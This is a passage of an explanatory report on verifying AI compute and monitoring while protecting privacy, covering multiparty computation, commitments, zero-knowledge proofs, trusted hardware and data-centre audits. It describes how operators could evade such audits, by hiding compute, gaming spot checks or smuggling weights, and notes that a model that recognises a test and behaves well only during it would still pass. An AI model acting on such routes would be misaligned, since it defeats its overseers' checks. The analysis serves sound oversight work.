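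Company screening would most directly become state surveillance if a government chose what the company searched for, and users would notice no difference. In *Big Brother Watch*, Britain lost partly because its agencies could use selectors linked to particular people without prior internal authorisation. A company today needs no outside approval to add a category to its classifiers, so a government that could persuade it to add one would gain the use of a mass-surveillance system without asking a court.

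## Learning one fact without seeing the rest

A police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb can open it and see everything inside, or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a bomb-sniffing dog, the officer can learn that the bag is safe without seeing the owner's medicines or letters. Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, used this example in a 2018 talk. He accepted that privacy and security sometimes conflict, but argued that people spend too much time debating how much of one to give up for the other, and too little looking for technology that reduces the conflict.

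He expects automation to help, because software can do the first look at the data and keep most of it from human eyes. One program is also easier to audit than hundreds of analysts, and it has no former partners to look up. (Staff at the NSA apparently did this often enough to have a name for it, "LoveInt".)

### Harder cases for the dog

Garfinkel imagines a dog that never makes a mistake. Real dogs do make mistakes, and each false alarm leads to a search. If a dog barks at 1 per cent of harmless bags, an airport that checks a million bags will open about 10,000 of them needlessly, and their owners will lose as much privacy as they would have without the dog. Dogs also react to their handlers. In 2011 Lisa Lit and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, led 18 handlers to believe that rooms contained drugs or explosives, then had them search the rooms with their dogs. The rooms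 contained neither, but the handlers reported alerts in more than 80 per cent of the searches. Software can have the same fault if its makers train it on analysts' past suspicions.

Police could also retrain the dog. Garfinkel considers dogs fairly accountable, since a bag's owner can see the dog and hear whether it barks. But the owner can't see what the dog has learned to find. Revealing a single fact can also be a serious intrusion. If a program told a government only which chatbot users were gay, that could get them killed in some countries. Garfinkel mentions a partial remedy by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, who showed in 2016 that an agency can often prove it is still applying the rule the public approved, without publishing the rule's details. Such a proof would expose secret retraining, but it would not help if the approved rule was a bad one.

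If the police took a dog to every front door in the country, each sniff would reveal very little, but it would still be mass surveillance. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 1983 that a dog sniffing luggage at an airport is not a search, partly because the sniff reveals only contraband. But in 2013 it held that bringing a drug dog onto someone's porch was a search.

Answers that each reveal only one fact can together identify a person. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question can halve the number of people who fit a description, so 33 questions are enough to single out one person among 8.2 billion (2³³ is about 8.6 billion). A system that reveals one fact at a time must therefore limit how many facts anyone can ask for.

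### Structured transparency

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) generalise the idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules agreed beforehand about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. A secret ballot is an old example, since everyone learns the result but nobody learns how a neighbour voted.

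Trask and colleagues describe three obstacles. Anyone who receives a copy of some information can reuse it for other purposes. Information also comes in bundles, so a driver's licence that proves someone's age to a doorman also shows him their address. And appointing an overseer to prevent misuse creates one more party who could misuse the information. They divide overcoming these obstacles into five components, and the table shows how each applies to AI monitoring.

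| Component | What it provides | Example in AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | A regulator learns how many training runs passed a limit without seeing any developer's code |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the data behind it | A chatbot company publishes how many users asked about nerve agents, with enough random noise to hide whether any one person is in the count |
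| Input verification | The recipient can check where the information came from | A chip signs its activity log, so inspectors know that the log came from a registered chip |
| Output verification | The recipient can check that someone processed the information correctly | An auditor confirms that a safety test ran on the declared model with the agreed code |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake has a guarantee about who can change the system | Adding a search term requires keys held by the company, a regulator and a court |

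A bomb-sniffing dog provides good input privacy but almost no flow governance, because whoever trains it decides what it looks for. Many of the cryptographic methods described below have the same weakness.

### A name in three phone-mast records

In the "High Country Bandits" case, the FBI wanted to identify someone who had robbed several banks. It collected records from phone masts near three of them and found one phone that had been near each bank at the right time. Its owner was one of the robbers. But the records covered about 150,000 phones, so the FBI also obtained the numbers of nearly 150,000 bystanders, and there was no established procedure for showing what it did with them.

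In *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (2014), Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum showed how to run this search without collecting readable records. Their method is a form of *secure multiparty computation*, in which several parties compute a result together without any of them seeing all the data. It relies on locks that can be put on and taken off in any order.

In a toy version, each phone has a small number, and three agencies each choose a secret power, say 3, 5 and 7. To lock a number, an agency raises it to its secret power, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. Phone 3 becomes 4 after the first agency's lock, 12 after the second's and 16 after the third's. If the third agency goes first, then the first, then the second, phone 3 becomes 2, then 8, then 16 again. The order doesn't affect the result, so the same phone always ends up as the same locked number, whichever mast recorded it.

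| Mast | Phones nearby | After all three locks |
|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 2, 3, 5 | 18, 16, 15 |
| Bank 2 | 3, 6, 7 | 16, 12, 19 |
| Bank 3 | 3, 5, 10 | 16, 15, 17 |

The agencies compare only the last column. The number 16 appears in all three rows, so they unlock it together and find phone 3. They can also see that some phone was near banks 1 and 3, but they can't tell that it was phone 5. A real system uses a divisor hundreds of digits long, since anyone could break this example by trying every power. It also adds a layer of encryption before the agencies receive the data, so that two records of the same phone look different until all the agencies have taken part.

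*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) describes an improved version that processed 150,000 encrypted records in 10.5 minutes, compared with nearly two hours for the original. If the search is about to reveal far more people than expected, any one agency can stop it by deleting its key. The protection fails if all the agencies conspire, because together they hold every key.

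The same method could help with false positives from chatbot screening. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 990 plotters and about a million innocent users. Suppose the chatbot company and the firms that sell synthetic DNA ran a joint search for people on both the flagged list and the customer lists. If half the plotters and 1 in 10,000 of the innocent users had bought DNA, the search would reveal 495 plotters and about 100 innocent people, and the companies would not have to show each other the rest of their lists. The real result would be worse, because biologists ask alarming questions and also buy DNA. If 1 in 100 of the innocent users were on both lists, the search would reveal about 10,000 innocent people, and only about 1 in 21 of the people revealed would be a plotter.

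Multiparty computation can find discrepancies as well as matches. Garfinkel describes a system for detecting tax fraud that compares one company's reported purchases with another's reported sales and reveals only the entries that disagree. He believed the Estonian government had used it. Governments could compare chipmakers' sales with data centres' declared purchases in the same way, which would reveal missing chips without either side publishing its accounts.

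### Fixing the evidence in advance

The owner of some data can hand over a fingerprint of it, called a *commitment*, so that nobody can change the data later without being caught. The fingerprint usually comes from a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 binary digits.

Suppose a developer finishes a training run on 1 March and records in its log that the run used 3 × 10²³ FLOP. It sends a regulator the log's fingerprint but not the log. In June the regulator asks to see the log, computes its fingerprint and checks it against the one it received. If the developer has since reduced the figure to 9 × 10²², the fingerprints won't match, and finding a false log with the right fingerprint would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The developer should also put a long random number in the log. Otherwise a regulator who knew the format could fingerprint a log with each plausible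 figure until one matched.

Commitments let a government target its surveillance when it might otherwise collect everything. The regulator holds nothing readable until it has a specific reason to ask. But the owner has to keep the original, because the fingerprint is useless without it. A chatbot company that deletes conversations after 30 days could not produce them for a later check, so committing to users' conversations would require the company to keep them longer.

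A developer can also commit to a log that was false from the start. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, proposes that the hardware create commitments while it runs the computation. The developer would later supply the original data in a secure data centre that both sides oversee. Software there would check the data against the commitments and test whether the work had followed the rules. The other side would see only the result.

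### Proving that a model passed

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a very small model has two secret weights, 3 and 6. The developer commits to each weight by raising 5 to the power of the weight, dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder, which gives 10 and 8. After the developer has committed, the auditor chooses a test, which is to double the first weight and add the second. The pass mark is 10, and the developer reports a score of 12.

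The auditor can check the score without knowing the weights. Doubling a weight corresponds to squaring its commitment, and adding weights corresponds to multiplying their commitments. So the auditor calculates 10² × 8 = 800, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. The auditor then raises 5 to the power of 12, the claimed score, and dividing the result by 23 also leaves 18. If the developer had claimed 13, the remainder would have been 21, and the auditor would have rejected the claim.

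With numbers this small, anyone could find the weights by trial and error, so a real scheme mixes in random numbers to prevent guessing. The score also reveals some information about the weights. If the auditor learned from another test that the weights add up to 9, they could work out both with simple algebra. A stricter proof would hide the score too and show only that it reached the pass mark.

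*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order of steps for real language models. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test passages, and the developer proves how well the committed model did on them. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer can't tune the model to the test.

The proof covers the finished model, not its training, so it could not show that a developer had stayed below a FLOP limit. Proofs of training exist, but one earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters, and training a large language model takes tens of thousands of steps. Liang and colleagues also warn against treating proof that a model passed a test as a broader guarantee of safety. A model that recognises the test and behaves well only during it would still get a valid proof.

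In their scheme the developer sees the test passages, which is a problem if the test concerns biological weapons. Harack points out that such a test may contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass them. He describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined in which the participants inspected the code together, then ran it on data that each kept secret from the others. The demonstration relied on protected hardware rather than cryptographic proofs alone.

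### Confirming that a warhead is real

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. If a treaty requires a state to dismantle warheads, inspectors must check that the warheads are real, but no state will let foreigners study its designs.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in the journal *Nature*. Inspectors would fire neutrons through a warhead and count how many came out at each point on the other side. The resulting picture would normally reveal the warhead's design, so the state being inspected first loads the detectors with the picture's negative. It gives each detector enough counts that a genuine warhead would bring the total to 1,000. If 300 neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead at some point, the state preloads that detector with 700. A genuine warhead therefore produces a blank picture, but a fake that lets 400 neutrons through at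 that point produces a reading of 1,100.

The state could try to cheat by preloading the fake's detectors with 600. To prevent this, inspectors have the state prepare two sets of detectors, then choose at random which set goes behind a reference warhead and which goes behind the warhead under test. A state that prepares one honest set and one dishonest set has an even chance of escaping detection in each round. Its chance of escaping detection in all of ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

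The 2014 paper tested the idea only in computer simulations. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston demonstrated it physically, using arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes in place of warheads. The detectors could tell different objects apart without recording a picture of a matching one. No treaty uses the method.

The inspectors also need a reference warhead they know is genuine, perhaps one they picked at random from a deployed missile. The corresponding problem for AI is to show that customers are using the same model that passed the test. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods. Developers have their own reason to want this proof, because it would help them notice if an insider had tampered with a model.

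### What the methods cost on large models

Running a model on data that the operator cannot read takes the most computing of these tasks. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) covers 62 systems that do this with multiparty computation or with encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data. The largest model that any of them ran under conventional protection had about 13 billion parameters, while the largest commercial models have more than a trillion. Das and colleagues project that a model of 70 billion parameters would need minutes to hours of computing for each token (a word or part of a word). The systems are hard to compare because only 1 of the 1,891 possible pairs has results reported under the same assumptions.

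Screening software can be much smaller than a chatbot, but even small models are slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites a system that needed about ten minutes on a GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters. At that speed, screening the 2.5 billion messages a day that ChatGPT received in mid-2025 would require about 17 million GPUs. The same paper puts the overhead of trusted execution environments, which protect data inside an isolated part of a chip, at less than 7 per cent.

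Proofs about a model are more practical. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and one passage of 512 tokens. They added up measurements of the separate operations rather than timing a complete run. The auditor can check the proof in under half a second. A safety test with 10,000 such passages would take about 15 days on a single GPU, or a few hours on a hundred. A developer could feasibly do this once for each model, but not for every answer the model gives its users.

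Commitments made with hash functions take very little computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a full zero-knowledge proof of one computation by a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds, while committing to the whole computation took 5.8 milliseconds. An auditor can then ask to see a few randomly chosen parts. This is much faster than a full proof, but it reveals the weights used in those parts and may miss a violation elsewhere.

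In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) tested spot checks on a model with 70 billion parameters. They divided the computation into 163 chunks, committed to the boundaries of all of them, and proved five: the first, the last and three chosen at random. A single false chunk among the other 161 has a 3 in 161 chance of being proved, or about 1.9 per cent. It would take 37 independent checks of the same fault to have an even chance of finding it, and 160 to have a 95 per cent chance. The process took about 19 hours for one very short text. Running the model in the exact arithmetic that the proof requires took more than 13 of those hours, and committing to the model's weights, which a developer does only once per model, took almost three. Committing to the chunk boundaries and proving the five chunks took 21 minutes. The method is also not zero-knowledge.

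The auditor must also choose the random chunks after the developer has committed. Lim and Yong showed on a small model that a developer who can predict the choice can cheat by making new commitments until none of the false chunks would be checked. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

Checking answers is much faster if nobody needs to hide the user's messages from the company running the model. With *Maverick* (2026), a laptop could use a 400-billion-parameter model on someone else's servers and verify its output at 7 to 15 tokens a second. So cryptography can protect a developer's secrets from an auditor with a tolerable amount of extra computing, but it can't yet hide millions of users' conversations from the company that screens them.

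### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen's "provably beneficial surveillance" would use mathematical proofs where they apply and real-world safeguards elsewhere, so the phrase doesn't promise mathematical certainty. He wants the system to protect liberties, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology. He proposes it as an alternative to "provably safe AI", which he thinks works only if well-meaning people build the AI.

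He also thinks surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is, which would make it easier to control. But he blames the abuses of past surveillance systems partly on a lack of competition and on a failure to share the work among people with different motives. The phone-mast protocol suggests one way to reconcile these points, which is to have a single system but give the keys to several agencies, none of which can read anything alone.

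The protocol also shows that more security need not mean an equal loss of privacy. With it, the FBI would have found the same robber without learning the other 149,999 numbers. Any delay would have been trivial in an investigation that took days.

But the benefit depends on the question officials ask. The same protocol would find everyone who had attended three protests just as quickly, without exposing anyone who had attended only two. Cryptography can guarantee that officials learn only the answer to their question, but it works the same way whether they are investigating a bank robbery or a demonstration. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of all such tools, and say that people should always ask for whom an information flow is ideal.

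Even a legitimate question can be too broad. Segal and colleagues also designed a search for a suspect's contacts, their contacts and so on. If each person has 30 contacts, a three-step search covers about 27,000 people. If the suspect recently phoned a popular pizza restaurant, a two-step search covers everyone else who ordered from it. The design keeps these people's numbers encrypted, but somebody still has to decide how many steps to allow. Segal and colleagues want the procedures for any search that touches unsuspected people's data to be public, even when the details of an investigation are secret. Laws and institutions should determine who approves the questions.

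### Activity that nobody declares

All these methods need data that somebody has already recorded and supplied. The phone-mast search works because phone companies keep records anyway, but it cannot find a robber who left his phone at home, however good the cryptography is.

An AI developer with a secret data centre could commit to nothing there and still truthfully prove that every model it had declared was safe. The neutron test has the same limit, because it confirms that the warheads presented for inspection are real but cannot detect any hidden in a warehouse. Inspectors have to find undeclared sites by other means, such as chip sales, satellite pictures and power readings. At a known site, Baker and colleagues' comparison of declared work with electricity use can reveal undeclared work, and cryptography could then limit how much inspectors learn about the declared work.

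None of those methods would find someone running an open-weight model on a computer at home. A government could require every capable computer to log its work and commit to the log, and promise to open the logs only on specific suspicion. Even if the contents stayed secret forever, the government would have put a recording device in every home with such a computer.

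## Verifying a data centre with trusted hardware

Suppose a company owns a data centre with 10,000 AI chips. It has promised its own government and a rival one to run only approved models there, with a filter that blocks help with weapons. The company refuses to show anyone the models, and its users don't want anyone reading their conversations, but both governments want proof that it is keeping the promise.

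Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow to cover every answer a busy service gives. A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a chip, offers a weaker guarantee but runs at close to normal speed, and it can report which software it started. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones already use small ones to check fingerprints and protect cryptographic keys. Cloud companies rent out larger ones that can run almost any program.

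### From start-up to audit

When a server in the data centre starts, it loads the firmware, then the operating system, then the program that runs the model. The chip uses a hash function to take a fingerprint of each layer and combines it with the fingerprints of the earlier layers. The final value, called the *measurement*, depends on every layer, so it would change if someone added a line of code to the program to copy conversations to a disk.

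The company could make up a measurement, so the chip signs each one with its own private key. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, the chip derives its key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

The signed report is called an *attestation*. Suppose a user opens the company's app to ask about a prescription. The app sends the server a random number, which the chip includes in its report so that the company can't reuse an old report. The app checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one expected for the published software. If they match, the app opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment, so the company's other machines handle only encrypted data.

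To answer the question, the chip has to decrypt it, which it does inside the processor. It encrypts whatever it sends to the separate memory chips with a key that no software can read. An administrator who copied the memory could not read the contents but could still see the pattern of memory use. A developer that rents servers can protect its model in the same way, by releasing the key to the weights only after checking the attestation for itself.

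After each answer, the program adds an entry to a log. An entry might record the time, the model, and fingerprints of the input and the output (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). An auditor can read the whole log without learning what anybody asked.

The auditor tests the log by picking entries at random. The company supplies the original data to another protected machine, which checks the data against the fingerprints, runs the model again and reports only whether the answer matches. If a share *p* of the entries is false, the chance that *n* checks find at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 3,000 checks, the auditor has a 95 per cent chance of catching a company that falsifies one entry in 1,000, whether the log has a million entries or ten billion.

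Rerunning a model exactly is hard because chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a calculator keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when it adds from the left, but 101 when it adds the two small numbers first. A difference like this can change a word in the model's answer, and an honest company would then fail the check. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, that auditors can reproduce answers exactly if the company also records details such as how many requests the chip processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a model of about 4 billion parameters.

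Recomputation also needs the user's original words, which a company may have deleted. The company could keep encrypted conversations for a day, let the auditor choose a sample, and then delete the rest. But the auditor could not recheck the deleted conversations later with better software. Cankaya values such later checks because anyone cheating would have to guess what future software might detect.

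### Services that already work this way

Companies have built much of this to sell privacy. Gloria Z describes services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil in which the user's app checks an attestation before sending the request to an environment the operator cannot see into. Google launched its version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google verifies the servers by attestation before Pixel phones connect to them (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company says that administrators have no access to the work running on the trusted machines and that these machines check one another before exchanging data.

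In June 2026 Apple extended its Private Cloud Compute service to Google's data centres. The hardware there includes Nvidia's AI chips, Intel's processors and a Google security chip, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the company keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. It also says that, for parts that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation that relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so one dishonest or careless manufacturer should not be enough to defeat the check.

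The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists similar services from several smaller providers, which already sell private use of AI models, as well as a preview version from Microsoft's Azure and a design paper from Anthropic. But most people's conversations with the leading chatbots still go to servers where the company can read them, as the screening described earlier requires.

Gloria Z hopes that governments could build on this market. An auditor would perform nearly the same check as a user's app, so a treaty would need a checklist for existing equipment more than a new kind of chip. Companies would pay for much of the engineering because customers want privacy. But customers mostly want protection from a nosy or careless operator. Defending servers against a foreign government with billions of dollars to spend would be the expensive part of the engineering, and a company gains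 little by doing it.

### Enforcing rules without readers

Gloria Z argues that a private AI service can still prevent misuse, because the rules can be part of the software that every request passes through. This is a reply to people who think the two are incompatible because nobody can stop a dangerous conversation that nobody can see. In the example, the filter runs inside the protected environment, before and after the model. If it flags a request, it passes it to another private system, which handles it under its own rules. The service can also check that a user is an approved virologist without linking their name to their questions. The auditor confirms that the filter is in place, and no person reads the chats.

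This is still mass surveillance, but it makes function creep harder to hide. If the measurement covers the list of forbidden subjects, a new list produces a new measurement, and users' apps can block the connection until the company publishes the change. If the list is secret, users learn only that it has changed, so they would still need a court or another independent body to approve its contents.

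Attestation does not show that the software is good. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that a protected environment does not by itself limit what a program sends out. A chip could correctly attest to a program that forwards every conversation to the police. Somebody has to read the code and check that the program on the server was built from it. Companies may resist having their code read, because it can contain techniques they want to hide from competitors.

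If the system wrongly bans a user, a person still needs to review the appeal. The user could choose to show the reviewer the conversation, and the fingerprint in the log would prove that the copy was genuine. But if the system reports people to the police, someone will have to read some conversations without the user's consent, and the claim that no person reads the chats will no longer be true.

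### What the log leaves out

Gloria Z separates three things that a verifier needs to establish:

- **Accuracy:** the company's declarations are true. If an entry says that a server ran model A for two seconds, it did not run model B, or model A for one second.
- **Permitted content:** the declared work follows the rules, so the model is an approved one and the request went through the filter.
- **Completeness:** the company declared everything its chips did.

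Random recomputation is a good test of accuracy. Attestation and code review can show that the content was permitted, as long as the measurement covers everything that affects the program's behaviour. The security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised gaps in this coverage when it audited WhatsApp's design. A setting outside the measurement could switch off a filter while the attestation still looked correct.

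Neither method shows that the log is complete. An attestation describes one protected environment, but the same machine can run another beside it, and neither has access to the other's activity. The company could leave forbidden work out of the log and fill it with true entries about permitted work. Recomputing more entries would not reveal the omission, since the auditor can only sample what is in the log.

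Even a small gap matters. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company diverts 1 per cent of this capacity to a secret training run. The run gets

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations a second,

so it reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, in 10⁷ seconds, or just under 116 days. It passes 10²² FLOP, above which the draft requires approval, in about 28 hours.

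To keep a year of hidden work below 10²⁴ FLOP, the verifier would have to account for all but 0.32 per cent of this data centre's capacity. With 100,000 chips, the margin would shrink to 0.032 per cent. Larger sites are easier to find but harder to audit, because the same share of their capacity can perform more computation.

Several kinds of evidence could narrow the gap. Power and network readings give an independent estimate of how busy the chips are, but Gloria Z is unsure how finely they can distinguish kinds of work. Counters inside the chips would be more precise, but they can reveal so much about each operation that they expose the data the chip is supposed to protect. Better evidence of completeness could therefore mean less privacy for users.

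Another method is to test what a machine holds in memory. The verifier requests a calculation on data the machine is supposed to hold, with a deadline too short for it to fetch the data from elsewhere. To show that no hidden model is present, the verifier can fill the whole memory with random numbers and ask about some of them. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours for their disks. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

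The log also needs protection. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* warns that an operator could show different versions of the log to different readers, or present an old version as current. The company, the auditor and some users' apps can catch both tricks by comparing their copies.

### When the party being checked owns the chips

Commercial trusted hardware mainly defends against hostile software and dishonest administrators, while guards, cameras and locked cages keep strangers away from the machines. Under a treaty, the party being checked owns the building and may have a government's help. With unlimited physical access and enough skill, it might extract secrets from the chips or make the chips misreport what they are running.

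Chips also leak information through side effects of their work, such as how long it takes or how much power it uses. Manufacturers have fixed many of these leaks after researchers found them, but some fixes would make the chips slower. The leaks threaten users as well as auditors, since someone who can infer what a protected chip is processing may learn what a user asked.

The arrangement also depends on a few manufacturers, chiefly AMD, Intel and Nvidia, which certify the keys in their own chips. Anyone who obtained the power to certify keys could produce valid-looking reports about software that never ran. All three companies are American, so China would have to trust firms that the US government can pressure, and the United States would face the same problem with chips designed in China.

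Inspecting the chips would not solve this, because outsiders can't verify the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Open designs, such as that of the OpenTitan security chip, would help because anyone can study them, and some commercial products already use them. But an inspector would still have to confirm that the factory followed the design.

Gloria Z thinks that researchers can fix most of these problems with enough testing and openness, and regards trust in the manufacturers' keys as the biggest open question. This view seems too hopeful for a treaty between rivals in the next few years. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to govern models in use. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial production, but Ansari judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

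Trusted hardware is much more promising when the company being checked broadly cooperates and the regulator mainly wants to catch carelessness or cutting corners for commercial reasons. Gloria Z adds that outside groups could use the same checks to verify that a government is not misusing AI for surveillance. But a government that wanted to cheat would be the hardest operator to catch, and it would have to agree to the checks.

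### Checking without a chip that both sides trust

Cankaya's design assumes that rival states will never trust the same advanced chip. It puts network taps on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside world. Each tap fingerprints all the traffic and sends only the fingerprints to the foreign verifier. The operator keeps the traffic itself and must later be able to explain any part of it.

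A tap records everything that crosses the cable, declared or not, so the auditor can sample from all of it. In the earlier example, the company wrote the log and could leave things out. If secret work sends its results out through the cable, the operator will have traffic it cannot explain. The tap would still miss work whose results stay inside the building, so the design also needs memory checks or other evidence of how the operator uses the chips' time.

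The verifier relies on a device that the operator has to allow into its building. To check that the device sends out only fingerprints, the operator uses a fibre splitter, which in its simplest form is two strands of glass fused together. The splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends, and the operator recomputes the fingerprints to confirm them. The splitter contains no electronics, so both sides can examine it under a microscope.

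When the verifier challenges a random sample, the operator feeds the original data into a sealed room in the same data centre. The room contains at least three small computing clusters with separate supply chains: one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster reruns the work and tests it against the rules, and a result leaves the room only if all the clusters produce the same result.

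The fast AI chips in these clusters may themselves be untrustworthy, so a small, simple device gives them the inputs without the operator's declared answer. A compromised chip then has to do the calculation because it has no answer to copy.

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The system does not have to make cheating impossible. A state that cheats but wants to stay in the agreement must avoid detection every time, so a modest chance of catching each violation may deter it.

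The weak point of this argument is that honest errors can look like cheating. Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 samples a day and one honest recomputation in 1,000 fails because of a software fault. The auditor would get about three alarms a day, as many as if the operator were falsifying one entry in 1,000 and the equipment worked perfectly. Cankaya recognises that a cheat could hide behind such faults, and that treating every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The two sides would need to measure the normal error rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate alarms, which the working paper leaves largely open.

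The design also intrudes on users' privacy more than its use of fingerprints might suggest. Cankaya wants to detect approved models doing forbidden work, such as running a covert influence campaign, which requires software to read what users wrote. In a fleet of 200,000 chips handling about 17 billion requests a day, 3,000 checks would cover roughly one request in 6 million. But the operator would have to keep everyone's conversations, or be able to recreate them, because it cannot know which ones the verifier will choose.

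A sample this small would almost never include the few questions a lone plotter asks about a virus. The audit can show whether the company runs the agreed filter on its traffic, but catching the plotter still depends on the filter.

Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a more detailed version of the tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, far less than the 100 gigabits a second of a typical link at the edge of a data centre, but existing network equipment already does similar work at that speed. They also calculate that, in the worst case, a large operator could smuggle a one-terabyte model past the device in under three days. Exact recomputation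 would prevent most of this smuggling.

### A data centre that both sides control

The Oxford proposal, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, would move the audit to a shared data centre, preferably in a neutral country. As in Harack's scheme from the previous section, both sides oversee the data centre, which checks the original data supplied by the operator against earlier fingerprints, runs the verifier's tests and reports only the result. The data centre would then wipe the data. The fingerprints can come from trusted execution environments or from monitored network equipment.

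The facility also keeps the verifier's own tests secret, such as questions about biological weapons. The other designs treat this secrecy as less important. Each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the facility's memory if someone attacked it.

The Oxford researchers suggest that if software can't settle an ambiguous case, a human assessor could look at some of the data and report only whether it complied. A person's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, so the strictest version would have assessors live and work in isolation for years. The researchers consider this unworkable in most situations.

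Cankaya's design never lets confidential data leave the monitored building, even in encrypted form, while the Oxford design could send users' conversations to another country. But a few shared facilities are easier to guard than a sealed room in every data centre. A national regulator could also use such a facility to show its citizens that it cannot read the data it checks.

The Oxford scheme cannot by itself verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet, because information can then enter and leave in too many ways. This has grown from a limited problem into a serious one since the proposal appeared in July 2025, because many people now use AI agents for long tasks that depend on such tools.

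### What exists in late 2026

The table shows how far each part has got and whose secrets it protects.

| Part | State in late 2026 | Whose secrets it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Private use of a model in a trusted execution environment | In commercial use | The user's, from the company running the servers; also the developer's, if it rents them |
| The same environment with rules and a log that a treaty auditor checks | The components exist, but no treaty uses them | The user's and the developer's, from the auditor |
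| Exact recomputation | Prototype, shown on a small model | None by itself; it depends on where the rerun happens |
| Attestation of a training run across thousands of chips | Still needs research | The developer's code, data and weights, from a regulator |
| Cankaya's network tap | Design and software simulation | The operator's and its users', from the foreign verifier |
| Cankaya's sealed audit room | Unbuilt | The same |
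| Jointly controlled data centre | Unbuilt | The operator's data, from the verifier; the verifier's tests, from the operator |
| Proof that no chip did undeclared work | No settled design | Depends on the evidence it uses |

Trusted hardware is less ready for training than for everyday use, mainly because of training's scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that protected environments on graphics chips could not yet cover work spread over several chips. Google's linked machines suggest that companies are overcoming this limit for answering requests, but a large training run needs hundreds or thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list tamper resistance and chip owners' privacy among the unsolved problems. They warn that careless designs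 could give governments a new means of surveillance.

The Oxford researchers think governments could start building a joint data centre immediately. But they acknowledge that its main security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and that developing a reliable way to verify what data centres compute would take a few years of serious work.

The designs that best suit rival governments are also in tension with services that protect users' privacy. Apple's and Google's services protect users by preventing the operator from reading their requests. The taps in Cankaya and colleagues' design work only if the operator can produce the original traffic on demand, and the design has the operator store the keys to any encrypted traffic. A protected environment could hold those keys and release them only to the audit room, but both governments would then have to trust the kind of chip that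 the low-trust design was meant to avoid.

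## What happens when dangerous models run on small machines

Rules about chips and data centres can leave most people alone because dangerous AI work currently needs large data centres. If that changed, the exemption for small-scale computing would cover dangerous work too, and governments would have to tolerate it or look for it in homes and offices. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, who works at MIRI, describes how this could happen and leave governments unable to impose a regime much like the MIRI draft, even if they later wanted one.

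### Why running a model is harder to control than training it

Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip, but a cluster of a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit internet connection.

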